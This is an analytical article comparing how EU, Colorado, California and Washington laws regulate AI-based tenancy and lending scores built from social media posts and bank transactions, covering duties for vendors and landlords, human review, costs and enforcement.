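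A score based on social media posts is much more likely to be illegal. The Commission's examples of banned practices include a private credit agency that uses "unrelated personal characteristics" to decide whether someone gets a housing loan. Another is a government system that rates people partly on their online activity and purchases, and makes it harder for low scorers to rent a flat. A landlord who rejected an applicant because a keyword search found "wasted" in an old post would be doing something similar to both.

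A tenancy score that uses bank transactions may or may not be banned, depending on which transactions it uses. Salary and rent payments are clearly relevant to a tenancy. But the Commission's examples of banned practices include an insurer using unrelated spending data from a bank to set life insurance premiums. A tenancy score that penalised people for where they shop would look similar.

It is less certain that the rule covers device traces. A website that records the model of an applicant's phone once may not be evaluating them "over a certain period of time", even if the phone has little to do with rent.

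Rewards can also count as unfavourable treatment, because people who don't get them are treated worse by comparison. A scheme that waived deposits for people with high shopping scores, as Sesame Credit reportedly did in China, might therefore be banned in the EU.

If a regulator investigates, the vendor and the deployer must each show that the data are relevant and the treatment is justified. Lenders can cite the Consumer Credit Directive, which specifies the data they may use. There is no equivalent EU law for landlords, so an unusual tenancy score is harder to defend.

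No regulator seems to have tested these rules through enforcement. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found no announced enforcement of the social scoring ban, although the enforcement provisions had applied since August 2025.

### Colorado's law after its delays

Colorado passed one of the first broad US state laws on AI in 2024. Its start date was moved from February 2026 to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, and the original never took effect.

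The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, dropped the requirements that were closest to the EU's. The law firm Davis Polk lists mandatory risk management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care among the omissions. The remaining provisions are mostly about telling people what happened.

The law covers home rentals, home purchases and lending. It applies if an automated system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, including by scoring or ranking people. So it covers a landlord who reads the whole application but gives real weight to a tenancy score. Small landlords are not exempt.

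A vendor must give the landlord a description of the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The landlord must tell applicants about the system before using it. If the system contributes to a refusal or to materially worse terms that limit access to the home, the landlord has 30 days to explain its role in the decision in plain language. The applicant can then ask for the system's name and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.

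An applicant could therefore learn that a score had used social media, which screening companies seldom disclose now. They might not learn how much the social media data counted, because the landlord only has to pass on what the vendor supplies, and either can withhold trade secrets if it says so.

Applicants can also correct inaccurate data, but not "opinions, predictions, scores". For example, an applicant could correct a record that wrongly included another person's bank transaction. But if the software read the applicant's joke as a sign of drug use, the vendor might call that reading a prediction and refuse to change it.

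The final right is to human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, look at the underlying evidence and have the authority to reverse the decision. As with disputes over screening reports, the landlord does not have to keep the flat vacant during the review.

Colorado's law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The state's Attorney General must adopt detailed rules by that date and proposed a draft in August. According to the blog Byte Back (2026), the draft sets standards for deciding when a system "materially influences" a decision and what counts as meaningful review. The Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a hearing for 26 October, so an adviser should look for the final version. Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's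 lawsuit could still delay the start.

### California's narrower rules

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decision-making in September 2025. They cover decisions to provide or deny housing and financial or lending services. Most small landlords are exempt because the rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, mainly those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million or those that trade in the personal data of at least 100,000 people or households.

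The rules also apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. They do not cover a landlord if someone who understands the score reviews it with other relevant information and has the power to decide differently. Colorado's law would still cover that landlord.

From 1 January 2027, a covered business must tell people before it uses such a system. It must let them opt out or, in many cases, offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. On request, it must explain how the system reached its result and how the business used it. Businesses have had to assess the privacy risks of new uses since January 2026, and they have until the end of 2027 to assess existing ones.

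The biggest gap for tenancy scores is that California's privacy law generally exempts data already regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which would include much of what screening companies sell. The law also exempts much of the data that lenders collect under federal financial privacy law. So although California's rules name both housing and lending, they may matter most for scores that large landlords build from their own data. Colorado's law covers several kinds of data that California's rules exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

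### Laws aimed at tenant screening

Some older state laws regulate tenant screening directly, whether or not it involves AI. Washington State requires landlords to tell applicants, before screening them, what types of information they will look at and what could lead to a refusal. A landlord who checks social media would therefore have to say so, although an applicant who sues over a missing notice can recover no more than $100 plus legal costs. Landlords must also give the reasons for any refusal in writing.

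Since 2024, California has barred landlords from using the credit history of applicants with a government rent subsidy unless they offer those applicants another way to prove that they can pay their share of the rent. The law addresses one of Louis's main complaints about SafeRent. But bank statements are an obvious alternative, so it may lead some applicants to hand over more intimate data than a credit report contains.

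### The federal effort to override state AI laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump tried to limit state regulation by executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told other agencies to consider withholding some funding from states with laws they thought too burdensome. He also criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name in the order.

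An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Congress does not seem to have passed such an act by early December 2026. The order targeted the duty in Colorado's law to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the state has since removed. Washington's screening law looks even safer because it regulates landlords rather than AI.

Supporters of a single federal standard argue that companies cannot reasonably follow different rules in every state. That is a fair complaint about definitions, since California and Colorado differ even on when human involvement exempts a decision from their rules. But overriding state laws without replacing them would leave renters with less protection, at a time when federal agencies have also stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability.

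### One product under each regime

Suppose a vendor trains a model on past tenants' rent payments. The model uses a year of each applicant's bank transactions and public social media posts to produce a score from 0 to 100 and a recommendation, which the vendor sends to the landlord. The table shows what the vendor and the landlord would have to do in each place.

| Law | Vendor | Landlord | Applies from |
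|---|---|---|---|
| EU social scoring ban | Be able to show that the posts and spending data are relevant to renting and the treatment is justified, or stop selling the score | Not use the score if it fails that test | 2 February 2025 |
| EU high-risk duties | Assess risks, check for bias, document the system, state its accuracy and register it; probably also take on the deployer's duties | Oversee the system, inform applicants and assess its effect on their rights if the landlord runs it; perhaps none of these if it only receives the score | 2 December 2027 |
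| Colorado | Document uses, data and limitations; report important updates; keep records for three years | Give notice, explain a refusal within 30 days, allow corrections and offer human review where commercially reasonable; keep records for three years | 1 January 2027 |
| California's automated decision rules | Mostly exempt if the score is a consumer report; otherwise give the landlord the facts it needs for a risk assessment | If large enough and without real human involvement: assess risks, give notice, offer an opt-out or appeal, and explain results, unless the data is exempt | 1 January 2027; risk assessments earlier for new uses |
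| Washington State's screening law | No equivalent duty | Disclose types of information and refusal criteria in advance; give written reasons | Already in force |

Only EU law might prevent the vendor from using the posts at all. In Colorado, the vendor could keep scoring them as long as it and the landlord made the required disclosures and did not break discrimination law.

### Cost, small landlords and enforcement

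Businesses object mainly to the cost. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes fears that Colorado's 2024 law would burden companies and drive technology firms out of the state. Fixed costs are higher per report for small vendors. If testing and documenting a score costs $200,000, that adds 40 cents to each report for a vendor that sells 500,000 a year, but $40 for one that sells 5,000. Strict rules could therefore leave only TransUnion and a few others in the market.

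The EU has made some allowance for this. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the July amendments simplified documentation for smaller companies. But a vendor that cannot afford to test its score at all leaves applicants to bear the consequences of its mistakes.

In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a sponsor of the state's new law argued that people refused housing by automated technology deserve to know the criteria and correct mistakes, without the law becoming "onerous" for business. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, stresses that the bill repealed significant parts of the original law. Of these, the loss of impact assessments seems the most serious for renters, because an individual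 explanation cannot reveal that a score leads to one group being refused far more often than another.

Small landlords have a good argument for lighter duties, because someone who lets one flat has no compliance staff and cannot examine a vendor's model. But applicants need protection from small landlords' decisions too. In its California survey, TechEquity found that 37% of landlords followed the screening company's score or recommendation without further review. Landlords with one to four homes made up 57% of the sample and 62% of those who skipped further review. These figures imply that roughly 40% of small landlords skipped it, compared with 33% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of about 400. They suggest that small landlords are no more likely than others to question a score.

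It makes sense for the vendor to do the testing and write the explanation, since it can do both once for thousands of clients. The landlord would still have to deliver the explanation and reconsider the decision. Colorado law partly follows this approach by requiring vendors to supply the necessary information. It also divides liability for discrimination according to fault, and generally voids contracts that would make one side pay for the other's discrimination.

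Enforcement is the weakest part of Colorado's law. Applicants cannot sue over a missing notice or a refused review, because only the Attorney General can enforce those duties. Until 2030, a company that breaks the rules will usually get 60 days to fix the problem before facing enforcement. Businesses can reasonably say that this spares them lawsuits over honest mistakes. Legislators gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for the work in the first budget year and assumed that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week. The work covers housing, lending, jobs, insurance, education and health care across the state.

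The EU can impose much larger penalties, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two. These penalties will not deter many vendors until a regulator opens a case. An applicant in the EU who suspects that a landlord has scored their posts can complain to the national authority responsible for the AI Act. They should probably also complain to the data protection authority, because regulators have more practice applying the GDPR's older rules.
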